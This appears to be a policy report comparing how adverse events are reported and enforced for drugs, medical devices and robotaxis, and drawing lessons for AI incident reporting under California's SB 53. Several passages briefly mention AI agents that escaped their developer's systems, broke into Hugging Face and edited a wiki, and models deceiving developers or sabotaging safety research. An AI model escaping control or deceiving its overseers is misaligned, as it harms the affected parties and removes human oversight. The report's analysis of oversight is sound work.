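The other estimate came from burn centres, which treat many of these patients. Fourteen of Canada's 22 centres replied, and they had admitted 250 cases, which gives a reporting rate of 10%. The disease is known to occur in at most about 1.3 cases per million people a year. That implies no more than about 240 cases in Canada over the six years, which also gives a rate of roughly 10%. Both estimates are approximate. Some burn-centre patients may have had a milder condition, and the eight centres that didn't reply probably had cases too.

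Reporting by the burn centres themselves appears to have been worse. Mittmann and colleagues tried to match the 25 reports to the 250 patients by age, sex, place and outcome, and found only three possible matches. Many reports were too incomplete to match reliably. But if three is close to the true number, nearly all the reports concerned patients these centres had not listed, and the specialists who saw most of the cases reported about 1% of them.

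### Why clinicians do not report

In 1976 the British drug safety physician William Inman proposed a list of reasons for not reporting adverse drug reactions, which became known as the "seven deadly sins". Researchers have since added to the list and asked health professionals in dozens of countries which reasons apply to them. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 such studies. The table shows how many studies each reason appeared in and the average share of respondents in those studies who cited it.

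| Reason | Meaning | Studies (of 65) | Average share of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Not knowing what to report, how or to whom | 56 | 37.8% |
| Lethargy | Lack of time or interest, forgetting, putting it off | 55 | 33.3% |
| Complacency | Believing that drugs on the market are already known to be safe | 30 | 28.6% |
| Diffidence | Fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion | 29 | 26.9% |
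| Insecurity | Believing that nobody can be sure the drug was the cause | 22 | 34.4% |
| No form | Having no reporting form to hand | 22 | 37.4% |
| Legal worries | Fear of a lawsuit | 19 | 19.5% |
| Indifference | Believing that one report makes no difference | 18 | 23.5% |
| No duty | Believing that reporting is someone else's job | 12 | 20.9% |
| Other fears | Fear of harming the patient, business relationships or confidentiality | 7 | 24.5% |

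Ignorance and lack of effort appear in about three times as many studies as legal worries do. The last column shows a smaller difference, with about a fifth of respondents citing legal worries in the studies that found them, compared with a little over a third for ignorance. The number of studies partly reflects which questions researchers asked, so it exaggerates how far ignorance outweighs fear. Surveys may also understate fear, since it is easier for a doctor to admit being busy than being afraid of a lawsuit.

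Even so, most of these reasons have little to do with concealment. *An Awareness of Pharmacovigilance Among Healthcare Professionals* (Putri, Ikawati and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 surveys, mostly from Asia, Africa and the Middle East, and found that between 25% and 73% of health professionals, depending on the survey, did not know that their country had a national centre for drug safety. For medical devices, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* estimates that about 45% of professionals have encountered a harmful event and about 17% have ever reported one.

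Patients fail to report adverse drug reactions for much the same practical reasons as doctors, even though they have no professional reputation to protect and no risk of being sued. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) found ignorance cited as a reason in 10 of 13 studies, and complacency and lethargy in six each, but did not find fear of legal trouble among the reasons.

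People also lose interest in reporting when their reports seem to have no effect. One interviewee told CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, that physicians felt their reports were "going into a big, dark hole". Physicians resisted a legal duty to report mainly because of the time it would take.

Training helps with ignorance, but García-Abeijon and colleagues note that reporting rates gradually fall again after the sessions end. A frontier developer has less excuse for ignorance than a family doctor, because it can pay specialists to know the reporting rules, while a doctor who sees dozens of patients a day may encounter a reportable reaction only occasionally. If a developer doesn't file, the reason is less likely to be ignorance of the rules and more likely to be the legal and commercial incentives described earlier.

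### Whether a legal duty makes clinicians report

The surveys suggest that requiring individual clinicians to report would have a limited effect. In the studies where "no duty" came up, about 21% of respondents gave it as a reason for not reporting. Suppose doctors report 6 of every 100 reactions, and a new law persuades everyone who gives that reason to report everything. If those doctors see a proportionate share of the missing cases, the law would add about 20 reports, raising the total to about 26 in 100. This estimate is generous, since someone who believes reporting is another person's job may also be busy or unsure how to do it.

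There is little evidence from countries that require health professionals to report. A health policy academic at York University in Toronto told a Canadian parliamentary committee in 2008 that France had required physicians to report without getting higher reporting rates, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. The academic gave no figures in that passage, so this is expert opinion. Spain's 1990 medicines law also required health professionals to report, and Alvarez-Requejo and colleagues found their ratio of 1,144 reactions per report while it was in force, so the law didn't produce full reporting. But their survey differed too much from the English one for a comparison to show whether the duty changed how much Spain's doctors reported.

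Canada is a better test because it changed its rules at a known date and put the duty on hospitals instead of individual doctors. Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Food and Drug Regulations* (2019) explains that previously only industry had to report, and that a potentially significant number of serious reactions were going unreported. Since December 2019, regulations under Vanessa's Law have required hospitals to report serious drug reactions within 30 days of first documenting them.

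Hospital reports rose sharply. According to the health department's own evaluation, quoted by the Western Standard, hospitals' share of all reports went from 1.3% to 9%. If the number of reports from everyone else had stayed the same, the number from hospitals would have increased about 7.5-fold. By the time of the evaluation, hospitals had reported 16,520 serious reactions, 678 of them fatal.

Those figures are good evidence that the duty changed what hospitals did, but they don't give a reporting rate, because nobody knows how many serious reactions occurred. Some of the increase may also be relabelling, since pharmacists who once reported as individuals may now send the same reports on their hospital's behalf.

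Many hospitals appear to have ignored the duty. The New Brunswick Health Council's *Analysis finds nearly 50% of hospitals across Canada failed to report* (2023) summarises a news investigation that found large differences between hospitals and raised doubts about whether the regulator was doing enough to guide them or enforce the rule. Some small hospitals may have had nothing to report, but few large ones could have, since Aung and colleagues estimate that 10% to 17% of hospital patients have some drug reaction, even if most of those reactions aren't serious.

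Canada's experience suggests that requiring organisations to report can increase reporting several times over. This is probably because a hospital can give someone the job and a procedure to follow, which addresses ignorance and lack of time more directly than telling thousands of busy doctors that they are breaking the law. But nearly four years after the requirement began, close to half of hospitals had still filed no reports.

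### Late reports from drug companies

Drug companies have had a duty to report for much longer, and they employ staff to meet it. Paul Ma, Iván Marinovic and Pinar Karaca-Mandic examined 1.6 million reports of serious, unexpected reactions that manufacturers sent to the FDA between 2004 and mid-2014. Each report was due within 15 days. Measured from the date a company said it had learned of the reaction to the date the FDA received the report, 9.94% of the reports, or about 160,000, were late, according to MDedge's *Drug manufacturers delayed reporting serious unexpected adverse events*.

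Companies were late more often with reports of deaths than with other reports. According to Andrews (2015), *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths*, an article from Marinovic's university, companies took between 16 and 90 days to forward 6.4% of reports involving a death and 5.2% of the others. They took longer than 90 days for almost 6% of reports involving a death and 4% of the others. These add up to about 12% of death reports and about 9% of other reports being late.

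A company might take longer to report a death because it wants to check the facts first, though the 15-day rule makes no allowance for that. The difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for the patient's age, sex and weight, the number of other drugs involved, and who had reported the event. Either deliberate delay or misplaced caution could explain it, and the data can't distinguish between them. But the difference is only about three percentage points, and it should be much larger if companies were routinely delaying reports of deaths on purpose.

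### Late reports from device makers

Device makers usually have 30 days to report an event. Alexander Everhart and colleagues studied 4.4 million of their reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Companies filed 71% of the reports on time and 13.6%, about 600,000, late. The other 15.5% had a missing or invalid date, so nobody can tell whether they were late. These figures come from *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025), a press release by the journal's publisher, BMJ Group. They don't support its opening claim that companies submitted more than 1.2 million reports after the deadline.

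News coverage often gives a combined figure of nearly 30%, which adds late reports to those without usable dates (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). Among reports with usable dates, 16% were late. Leaving out the date is a separate failure, because no one can then check whether the company met the deadline.

The table compares lateness in the two industries. The device percentages include undated reports in the total, so the true figures could be higher.

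| Type of report | Deadline | Share known to be late |
|---|---|---|
| Drug: patient died | 15 days | About 12% |
| Drug: other serious, unexpected reaction | 15 days | About 9% |
| Device: patient died | 30 days | 7.4% |
| Device: injury | 30 days | 12.8% |
| Device: malfunction | 30 days | 14.0% |

Device makers reported deaths faster than any other kind of event, the opposite of the pattern for drugs. That is a reason to doubt that companies generally delay reporting the worst events. But MedTech Dive reports that the records often misclassify deaths as injuries or malfunctions. If companies were slowest to report the deaths they misclassified, the 7.4% late rate for deaths would be too low. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on the highest-risk class of devices were late, compared with 6.9% for the lowest-risk class.

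Three of the more than 3,000 manufacturers and 13 of the more than 88,000 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. The typical manufacturer's rate of late reporting was therefore much lower than the overall rate. There are far fewer frontier AI developers than device makers, so one company's reporting habits could determine the rate for the whole industry.

About two-thirds of the late reports arrived more than 180 days after the company learned of the event. This looks more like companies clearing old backlogs in bulk than companies running a little slow, because small delays would have put most late reports soon after the deadline.

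BD, an infusion pump maker and one of the companies with the most late reports, gives this kind of explanation. A spokesperson told MedTech Dive that after an inspection in March 2020, BD reviewed 2 million service records dating from 2018 and reported the events it found. The company said these events were not customer complaints it had delayed passing on. This account serves BD's interests, but it fits the pattern in the dates.

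If BD is right, its record on lateness is poor partly because it reviewed its old service records. A competitor that never reviewed its own would have filed fewer reports and appeared more punctual. Anthropic's search of its logs raises the same problem, since one of the incidents it found was about seven months old. A regulator that ranks companies by lateness should therefore count events found in a company's own review separately.

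### Delay before the deadline starts

A company's deadline covers only part of the time between an injury and a report. The patient has to see a doctor, the doctor has to suspect the drug, and one of them has to report it. For several drugs, *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* measured the time from the start of the reaction to the FDA's receipt of the report. For well-known reactions to three drugs, the median was between 99 and 126 days. The medians were longer for reactions that were not yet known, at about 328 days for the antibiotic telithromycin, 238 for the diabetes drug exenatide and 173 for the stop-smoking drug varenicline.

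Those medians fell after the FDA publicly warned about the reactions, to 16 days for telithromycin, 87 for exenatide and 57 for varenicline. Doctors and patients probably learned from the warnings what to look for and reported current cases quickly, since the companies' 15-day limit hadn't changed. A manufacturer that meets its deadline can therefore still file a report almost a year after the injury, and the delay is longest for new hazards, where a warning would be most useful.

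### Reports that never arrive

Both studies of manufacturers cover only reports that the companies eventually filed, so they measure how many filings arrive on time but not how many events companies never file. If a company learned of 1,000 reportable events, filed 500 within the deadline and discarded the rest, its on-time rate in these studies would be 100%.

In Becker's Hospital Review's *Research reveals drug manufacturers delay reporting patient harm to FDA*, Karaca-Mandic said the drug study's findings probably understate the problem too, because a company can avoid filing an urgent report by classifying a serious reaction as non-serious. A company can also enter a later date for when it first heard of the event, which makes a late report look on time. The FDA has sent companies warning letters about both practices, according to Andrews.

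The 90% on-time figure for drug companies is a share of the reports they file, while the 6% figure from Hazell and Shakir's median study is the share of reactions that reach the regulator. The two figures therefore don't show that companies with a legal duty report 15 times as reliably as doctors. To find the share of events that manufacturers file, researchers would need a separate record of what the companies had been told, which the FDA seldom has. Ma told Andrews that only about 30,000 of the 640,000 reports in 2013 went directly to the agency. For the rest, the manufacturer usually heard first, and the FDA depended on it to pass the report on.

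## How non-reporting is found and punished

A fine for not reporting deters a company only if someone can discover that a report is missing. Regulators learn of missing reports from victims, employees, police or hospital records, inspections of company files, and comparisons of filings with data that someone else holds. Drug, device and vehicle regulators have used all of these methods. AI regulators so far have only some of them, and in most of the cases below, someone inside or outside the company had to prompt the regulator to look.

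### A letter from seven employees

In September 1999 the FDA approved the Ancure device, which surgeons used to repair a bulging section of the body's main artery. Its delivery system sometimes jammed inside the patient. Over the next 19 months the manufacturer, Endovascular Technologies, filed 172 reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths. It later admitted that it had held back another 2,628, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2003). The missing reports covered 12 deaths and 57 emergency procedures in which surgeons had to switch to a more invasive operation.

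The company had therefore filed about 6% of the reports it owed, coincidentally the same as the median reporting rate in the drug studies described earlier. But Endovascular knew about every malfunction, because the FDA had approved the device on the condition that a sales representative attend each operation, and staff repeatedly tabulated the failures. Nearly all of the missing reports were missing because the company decided not to file them. From the filed reports, the FDA would have seen about one problem for every 44 devices sold, when the true figure was more than one for every three.

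An FDA inspection of the company's headquarters in July 2000 did not uncover the missing reports. The FDA official asked for all complaints about one type of malfunction, and the company supplied a list of 55, although it knew of hundreds. In October seven employees wrote anonymously to the FDA. The FDA's *Office of Criminal Investigation 2003* mentions two anonymous letters and an inquiry from the office of Senator Edward Kennedy. In March 2001, after an internal investigation, the company took the device off the market and told the FDA about the missing reports.

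Endovascular pleaded guilty to ten felonies in June 2003 and agreed to pay $92.4 million, or about $35,000 per missing report. BioWorld put the 2002 sales of the aneurysm business at about $63 million, so the penalty was about a year and a half of sales. For Guidant, the parent company, it was less than 3% of one year's sales. Guidant later pleaded guilty to not reporting safety problems with its defibrillators and agreed to pay more than $296 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Pleads Guilty for Not Reporting Defibrillator Safety Problems*.

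The dental company Dentsply was caught through a private lawsuit. Dentists had complained that patients treated with one of its cements suffered fractured teeth and cracked crowns, but Dentsply filed no reports. US law lets a private citizen sue a company for defrauding the federal government and keep part of the proceeds. Dentsply had sold the cement to the military and to veterans' hospitals under contracts that required compliance with FDA rules, so its failure to report made its bills false. It paid $600,000 in 2003. A private citizen could bring a similar suit against an AI developer if its federal contracts made payment conditional on complying with a reporting law.

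### Roche's 80,000 unread reports

An inspection worked much better at Roche, the Swiss drug company. In May 2012 the UK's medicines regulator made a routine visit to its British site in Welwyn and found 80,000 reports from a support programme for American patients. Roche had never assessed whether EU rules required it to pass them on. They included 15,161 reports of deaths, according to Medical Xpress' *Roche probed over faulty drug-safety reporting* (2012). RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, also counted about 23,000 suspected adverse reactions among the neglected material.

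Nobody knew how many of the deaths were related to Roche's drugs. Many patients in such programmes are seriously ill, and some die of the disease the drug is meant to treat. Roche had the reports in its files but had failed to evaluate whether the events were reportable. No hospital or victim could have told the regulator about that failure, so someone had to go to the company and look through its files.

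The European Medicines Agency opened a formal procedure against Roche in October 2012, covering 19 medicines. It was still updating its findings in July 2016, more than four years after the inspection. The European Commission eventually closed the case because it was satisfied with Roche's remedial work. EMA's *European Commission closes infringement procedure against Roche* mentions no fine.

Regulators had no reason to think that Roche was hiding the reports, which may explain why they treated it much more gently than prosecutors treated Endovascular. The inspection methods also differed, since the FDA inspector at Endovascular relied on a list that the company had prepared, while the inspectors at Roche examined how it handled its reports. An AI regulator that can only question a developer would, like the inspector at Endovascular, have to rely on what the company provides.

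### The Cruise crash

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors (GM), filed its reports on time but committed an offence by leaving out the worst part of the crash.

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, which called for pulling over instead of staying put, so the car started moving again with the woman underneath. It reached 7 miles per hour and dragged her about 20 feet.

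When Cruise issued its first press statement that night, its staff did not yet know about the dragging. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew, including senior leaders and some of the people about to brief officials. Cruise later published these findings from a review it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The company planned to play officials a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the whole video clearly, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed.

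That afternoon Cruise filed the one-day report that the Standing General Order required. On its form, NHTSA asked for a written description of events before, during and after the crash, but Cruise left out the dragging. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the written account, and it also omitted the dragging from its ten-day report. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* sets out this sequence. Cruise first described the dragging in an updated report the following month, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter.

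California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, learned from another government agency that Cruise had shown it only part of the video. Cruise had briefed several authorities separately. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage it saw on 3 October ended at the car's first stop. The DMV asked for the rest and received it on 13 October. It did not name the other agency, but NHTSA had held the full video for ten days by then.

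Whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone is still arguable. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors and concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude and a fixation on correcting news stories that blamed the robotaxi for the original collision. The firm also criticized Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" to disclosure (quoted in Fortune, 2024). But Cruise paid for the review, and the finding on intent mainly concerned the spoken briefings. Federal prosecutors charged the company over the written report, alleging that it had provided a false record with intent to influence the investigation, and Cruise accepted responsibility for that charge.

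### What the omission cost Cruise

The penalties came from three authorities over 13 months:

| Date | Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California DMV | Immediate suspension of the permit for commercial driverless service |
| 30 September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million civil penalty under a consent order |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 criminal fine, a safety compliance programme and three years of supervision |

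The consent order also required Cruise to submit a corrective plan, according to Chapman's Associated Press story *NHTSA* (2024). Cruise maintained that its review was reasonable and made in good faith. In the criminal case, prosecutors agreed to defer prosecution, partly because Cruise had investigated itself thoroughly, published the results and handed over some privileged documents.

The two fines total $2 million. Cruise had lost more than $10 billion since GM bought control of it in 2016, according to Michigan Public (2024). That averages over $3 million a day, which is more than the two fines combined.

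The suspension hurt Cruise much more. The company stopped operating across the country, nine employees, including senior staff, left in December, and the chief executive also left. GM cut its spending on Cruise, which it had expected to earn $1 billion a year by 2025, and gave up on robotaxis in December 2024. Not all of this resulted from the concealment. Cruise had been losing money for years, and the DMV gave two grounds for the suspension, that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise might have been suspended even if it had reported candidly. But the omission added the second ground, brought in the prosecutors and made it harder for officials to trust what Cruise told them afterwards.

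The DMV could act within eleven days of receiving the video because Cruise needed its permission to operate. AI developers don't need a permit to train or release a model in California, so the state has nothing similar to suspend. The state report of November 2026 recommends a power to order emergency shutdowns, which would be closer to the DMV's power than any fine.

### Tesla's late crash reports

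NHTSA compared the dates on Tesla's crash reports and found that the company had filed many of them "several months or more" after the crashes. The agency opened an inquiry in August 2025. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed (Claims Journal, 2025).

In October the agency sent Tesla a list of about 120 suspect reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) required the date Tesla first had notice of each crash. Those dates could decide the case, because the Standing General Order's deadline runs from notice rather than from the crash. A report filed six months after a crash might be lawful if faulty software had hidden the crash from Tesla until the day before, but not if an employee knew of it in the first week.

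The agency also asked Tesla to list every system outage since August 2021 that might have affected reporting, and to explain entries that listed a report's source as "Internal Data Process Review". NHTSA understood that Tesla had gone back through older data after realising that its systems had missed some crashes. As with BD's infusion pumps, some of the late reports may exist only because the company searched for incidents it had missed.

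One of NHTSA's questions came from a story in The Independent about a crash that killed four people, which Tesla attributed to a drunk driver. NHTSA asked why Tesla had not reported it. Journalists have since begun comparing Tesla's reports with news coverage. Tesla withholds the description of the crash in nearly all its reports, but the city, month, road, vehicle and time remain public. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (2026) matches those details to fatal accidents in the local press. This reveals what happened in crashes that Tesla did report. Finding unreported crashes requires starting with news stories and looking for matching reports, as NHTSA did with The Independent's story.

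Tesla's answers were due on 21 November 2025. More than a year later, no finding or penalty appears to be public. NHTSA can seek up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. At that rate, a single report filed 180 days late could cost $5 million, five times California's maximum fine for a developer that never files an AI incident report. The $1.5 million that Cruise paid is a better guide to what companies pay in practice. Still, unlike a flat fine, a penalty that grows daily gives a company that has already missed the deadline a reason to file.

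### Which of these routes exist for AI

| Route | Older example | Position for AI developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Drug patients who complain to the regulator | Works only if the victim notices and can trace the cause. Hugging Face noticed, but most of the other organisations apparently did not |
| Police and hospital records | Police files showed that Tesla's data missed most crashes | No comparable record. Police and hospitals do not routinely note whether an AI system was involved |
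| Inspection | Roche | No routine inspections. The EU can demand documents, and California's attorney general can issue subpoenas |
| Employees | Endovascular, Dentsply | Legal protection exists but is narrow in California |
| Rival data | Press reports of Tesla crashes | Traces on the open web, such as the agents' edits to the German wiki |
| Another agency | Cruise | Possible once New York and Illinois start receiving reports in 2027, if confidentiality rules let the states compare them |

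The open web has been the most productive of these for AI, but it exposes only models that got outside their developer's systems and left public traces. Volunteers would find no trace there of a model that deceived its developer on an internal server, which is the kind of event California's law covers.

In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, but only the attorney general can sue to fine a developer for not filing one. SB 53 gives the office no power to enter a developer's premises, read its logs or audit its filings, so if a developer files nothing, the office cannot tell on its own whether there was an incident to report.

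The attorney general has general investigative powers, and Rob Bonta used them to subpoena OpenAI before suing the company. A subpoena requires some initial suspicion, is slower than an inspection, and relies on the company's own staff to gather the material.

The California Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from Hugging Face itself, days after the attack. But according to OpenAI's published timeline, OpenAI warned Hugging Face. An official with access to the alerts and messages from those days could quickly establish how OpenAI found out.

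The European Commission has stronger powers over general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and other information from a provider, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and fine a provider that refuses or gives misleading answers. Those powers should extend to logs if the Commission needs them to judge compliance. It is not publicly known whether the Commission has asked any developer for logs.

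In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and other US developers also accepted a White House framework that includes independent auditing. Duball describes it as nonbinding, and OpenAI's own head of global affairs said the companies would have to make the commitments more specific. An auditor hired by a company can find unreported incidents, but the regulator may never hear of them unless the auditor has a duty to pass them on.

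### The first complaint under SB 53

There is no public record of any authority fining a developer for failing to report an AI incident. The earliest known allegation of an SB 53 breach concerned a different duty in that law, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

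OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first to reach that level. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore called for safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which its tests indicated this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and saw no ambiguity. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

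The Midas Project could make its case by comparing the framework with OpenAI's safety report on the model, because both were public. Incident reports are confidential, so nobody outside government can check whether a developer suspected of hiding an incident has told the state about it. Outsiders can therefore police the safety promises in SB 53 far more easily than the reporting duty.

### Whistleblowers at AI companies

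AI has no routine inspections and no outside record of incidents, so detecting non-reporting depends more on employees than it does for cars. The non-reporting in the Endovascular case would probably have lasted longer if seven employees had not written to the FDA. They were able to help because they knew the official list was false.

Under SB 53, a developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company that the developer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It may not cover contractors, or an engineer on another team who finds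 signs of an escaped agent in the server logs. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

California's general whistleblower law fills part of the gap. It protects any employee who tells a government agency about a suspected breach of the law, such as a developer hiding a reportable incident. It helps much less with events below the reporting threshold, because not reporting one breaks no reporting law. An OpenAI employee who wanted to tell the state about the agents' activity in June 2026 would have had to argue that it posed a catastrophic risk, the same element that makes the deception category so hard to apply.

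EU law is broader. Its whistleblower directive, which now covers breaches of the AI Act, also protects contractors, former staff and job applicants, and in some circumstances people who go to the press.

OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent safety evaluators, the Wall Street Journal reported, according to Duball's summary. One of the three confirmed that they had been OpenAI's point of contact with METR and Redwood Research for the reviews of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's spokesperson said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust that the company's work requires.

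What they shared is not public, so it is unclear whether they exposed something OpenAI wanted to hide or were careless with material it had good reason to protect. A company that lets evaluators see its most sensitive systems does need rules about what employees may share. Either way, SB 53 would probably not have protected them for talking to the evaluators, because it does not list outside research groups as recipients. Other employees may decide to take any concern straight to the attorney general or to keep it to themselves. Keeping quiet would be worse for the public, since evaluators can often understand a technical problem that a prosecutor's office cannot.

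SB 53 also offers informants no money. By contrast, the person who brought the private suit against Dentsply had a claim to part of the settlement, which is some compensation for risking their career.

### Whether punishment drives incidents underground

Many safety specialists worry that harsh penalties lead people to hide mistakes. A pilot who expects to lose her licence for admitting that she drifted into the wrong airspace will say nothing, and the confusing chart that misled her will mislead the next pilot. OpenAI's legal trouble after its admissions could likewise lead AI developers to hide their mistakes.

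US aviation deals with this by treating the mistake and the concealment separately. NASA runs the voluntary scheme mentioned earlier so that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the body that punishes pilots, never handles the raw reports, and it removes the names before it shares anything. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still record it, but it waives the penalty provided that:

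- the pilot filed within ten days
- the violation was inadvertent and did not show a lack of competence
- no crime or accident was involved
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years

Similarly, the FAA generally does not fine an airline that reports its own inadvertent violation before the agency learns of it, stops the violation at once and makes a lasting fix.

These protections do not cover dishonesty. Operators must notify accident investigators immediately after an accident, and the FAA can revoke all the certificates of a pilot who falsifies records. A pilot is therefore better off admitting an honest mistake than hiding it.

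AI regulators could copy much of this, but two features of aviation would be hard to reproduce. The FAA can offer a credible waiver because it is the main body that would otherwise punish the pilot. California's emergency office cannot make promises on behalf of the many other authorities and plaintiffs that might sue an AI developer. Pilots also file because controllers watch them on radar and might catch them anyway. A waiver is worth little to a developer that expects nobody to find out, so immunity for reporters depends on inspection or some other means of detection.

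A waiver on the aviation terms would also exclude the worst cases. A break-in at another company causes damage and may be a crime, so a rule modelled on the pilots' scheme might have denied OpenAI a waiver for the attack on Hugging Face. But such a rule would have covered the agents' first escape in May, before that attack.

The device and vehicle cases only modestly support the fear that punishment makes companies hide incidents. Endovascular hid 2,628 events to protect sales, because accurate reports would have shown how often its product jammed. It was not avoiding a legal penalty for honest reporting. Cruise was preoccupied with its reputation. For companies like these, a credible threat of detection probably matters more than a promise of leniency.

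The fear is more justified for a company that finds old incidents by searching its own records, as Anthropic did and as Tesla may have done. Fining such a company heavily for lateness would discourage its competitors from searching theirs. A regulator could waive the fine for any incident that a company finds on its own and reports promptly, and keep the heaviest penalties for false statements about when the company found out. To enforce this distinction, the regulator would need internal records showing when an employee first knew of the incident, as NHTSA demanded from Tesla.

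## How good the reported data are

Reports can be truthful and on time but still be of little use to a regulator. Blank fields, repeated filings and withheld descriptions are more common problems than false reports like Cruise's.

### Gaps and duplicates in drug reports

To judge whether a medicine caused a reaction, a reviewer needs to know at least who the patient was, why they took the drug and when the reaction began. *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases* (Dedefo, Kassie and colleagues, 2025) checked how often reports on three classes of diabetes drug included such details. Of 269,763 US reports from 2014 to 2023, half lacked the date of the event, 49% the patient's age and 39% the reason for taking the drug. Only 30% had all seven details the study looked for. Without the date, a reviewer may be unable to tell whether the reaction began before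 or after the first dose.

Reports of serious reactions gave the date 61% of the time, compared with 42% for other reports. The study used the public version of the database, which leaves out some details that reporters enter on the form, so FDA staff may have more information.

One event can also produce several reports. A patient may write to the FDA while her doctor tells the manufacturer, which has to pass the report on. If a journal publishes the case, several companies that sell the drug may each report it. *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics* (Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,297 reports that FDA staff had gathered for 12 safety reviews and classed 901 of them, or 39%, as duplicates. Those 901 reports described only 237 cases, one of which had generated 21 reports. Counting reports instead of cases would have overstated the number of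 cases by about 41%.

No standard correction would fix this, because the share of duplicates ranged from none of the 101 reports in one review to 51 of 54 in another. The 39% also doesn't apply to the whole database, since the sample came from reviews of suspected hazards. For the World Health Organization's global database, *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* gives a duplicate rate of 2.5% overall, 5% for deaths, and 11% for cases from published articles. That estimate may be too low, because it covers only the half of reports with enough detail to check, and duplicates are hardest to spot when fields are blank.

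Duplicates are also hard to remove because they rarely look identical. In the FDA sample, only 16% of the duplicate sets agreed on all seven details compared, and only 29% listed the same reactions. Dedefo and colleagues treated US reports with different case numbers as duplicates only if nine fields matched exactly, a rule that would miss most duplicates like those in the FDA sample. They had already excluded cases from published articles, which probably removed many of the duplicates.

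### Convenient coding and publicity

Reports of the same case can list different reactions because someone has to translate a patient's story into standard medical terms, and more than one term may fit. A company can therefore choose the term that suits it.

The slimming drug dexfenfluramine is the best-known example. Doctors already knew that it could cause primary pulmonary hypertension, a dangerous rise in blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, but not that it could damage heart valves. Lexchin (2015) writes in *Why are there deadly drugs?* that many of the manufacturer's reports listed the lung condition first and the valve damage second, and suggests that the company may have wanted to play down the new problem. Anyone who read only the first reaction on those reports would have seen a known side effect.

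The evidence of motive is weak. Lexchin's article is a short commentary that relies on a 2001 book about the drug, and a doctor could honestly list the deadlier condition first. But the order of the terms could mislead a reader whatever the reason, and a regulator that checked only whether the company had filed a report would have found nothing wrong.

Publicity also distorts the data, because people report more when a hazard is in the news, an effect specialists call stimulated reporting. Suppose a drug causes 1,000 reactions a year and doctors report 6% of them, so the regulator receives 60 reports. If a television programme about the drug raises the reporting rate to 12%, the regulator receives 120 reports the next year, even though the drug is no more dangerous.

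A real increase can be just as hard to interpret. Reports to the FDA of serious drug reactions rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, and Lexchin notes that they grew four times as fast as outpatient prescriptions. Greater use of medicines therefore explains only part of the rise. The rest could reflect more dangerous drugs, sicker patients or doctors becoming more willing to report, and no one can distinguish these explanations from the reports alone.

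### What crash reports leave out

The Standing General Order produces more uniform data than the drug system because a limited group of companies fills in the same form. But NHTSA, which publishes the data on its web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns users there about several defects.

A company must report an alleged crash even if it hasn't verified the facts, so first reports are often incomplete. It must send an update if it receives new information, but it doesn't have to look for any. One crash can therefore have several reports. Earlier versions of the order could also require separate reports from the vehicle's manufacturer, its software developer and its operator. NHTSA told users that the total number of reports was "not a meaningful safety metric". The 2025 amendment generally makes one company responsible for reporting each crash, unless another has different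 information.

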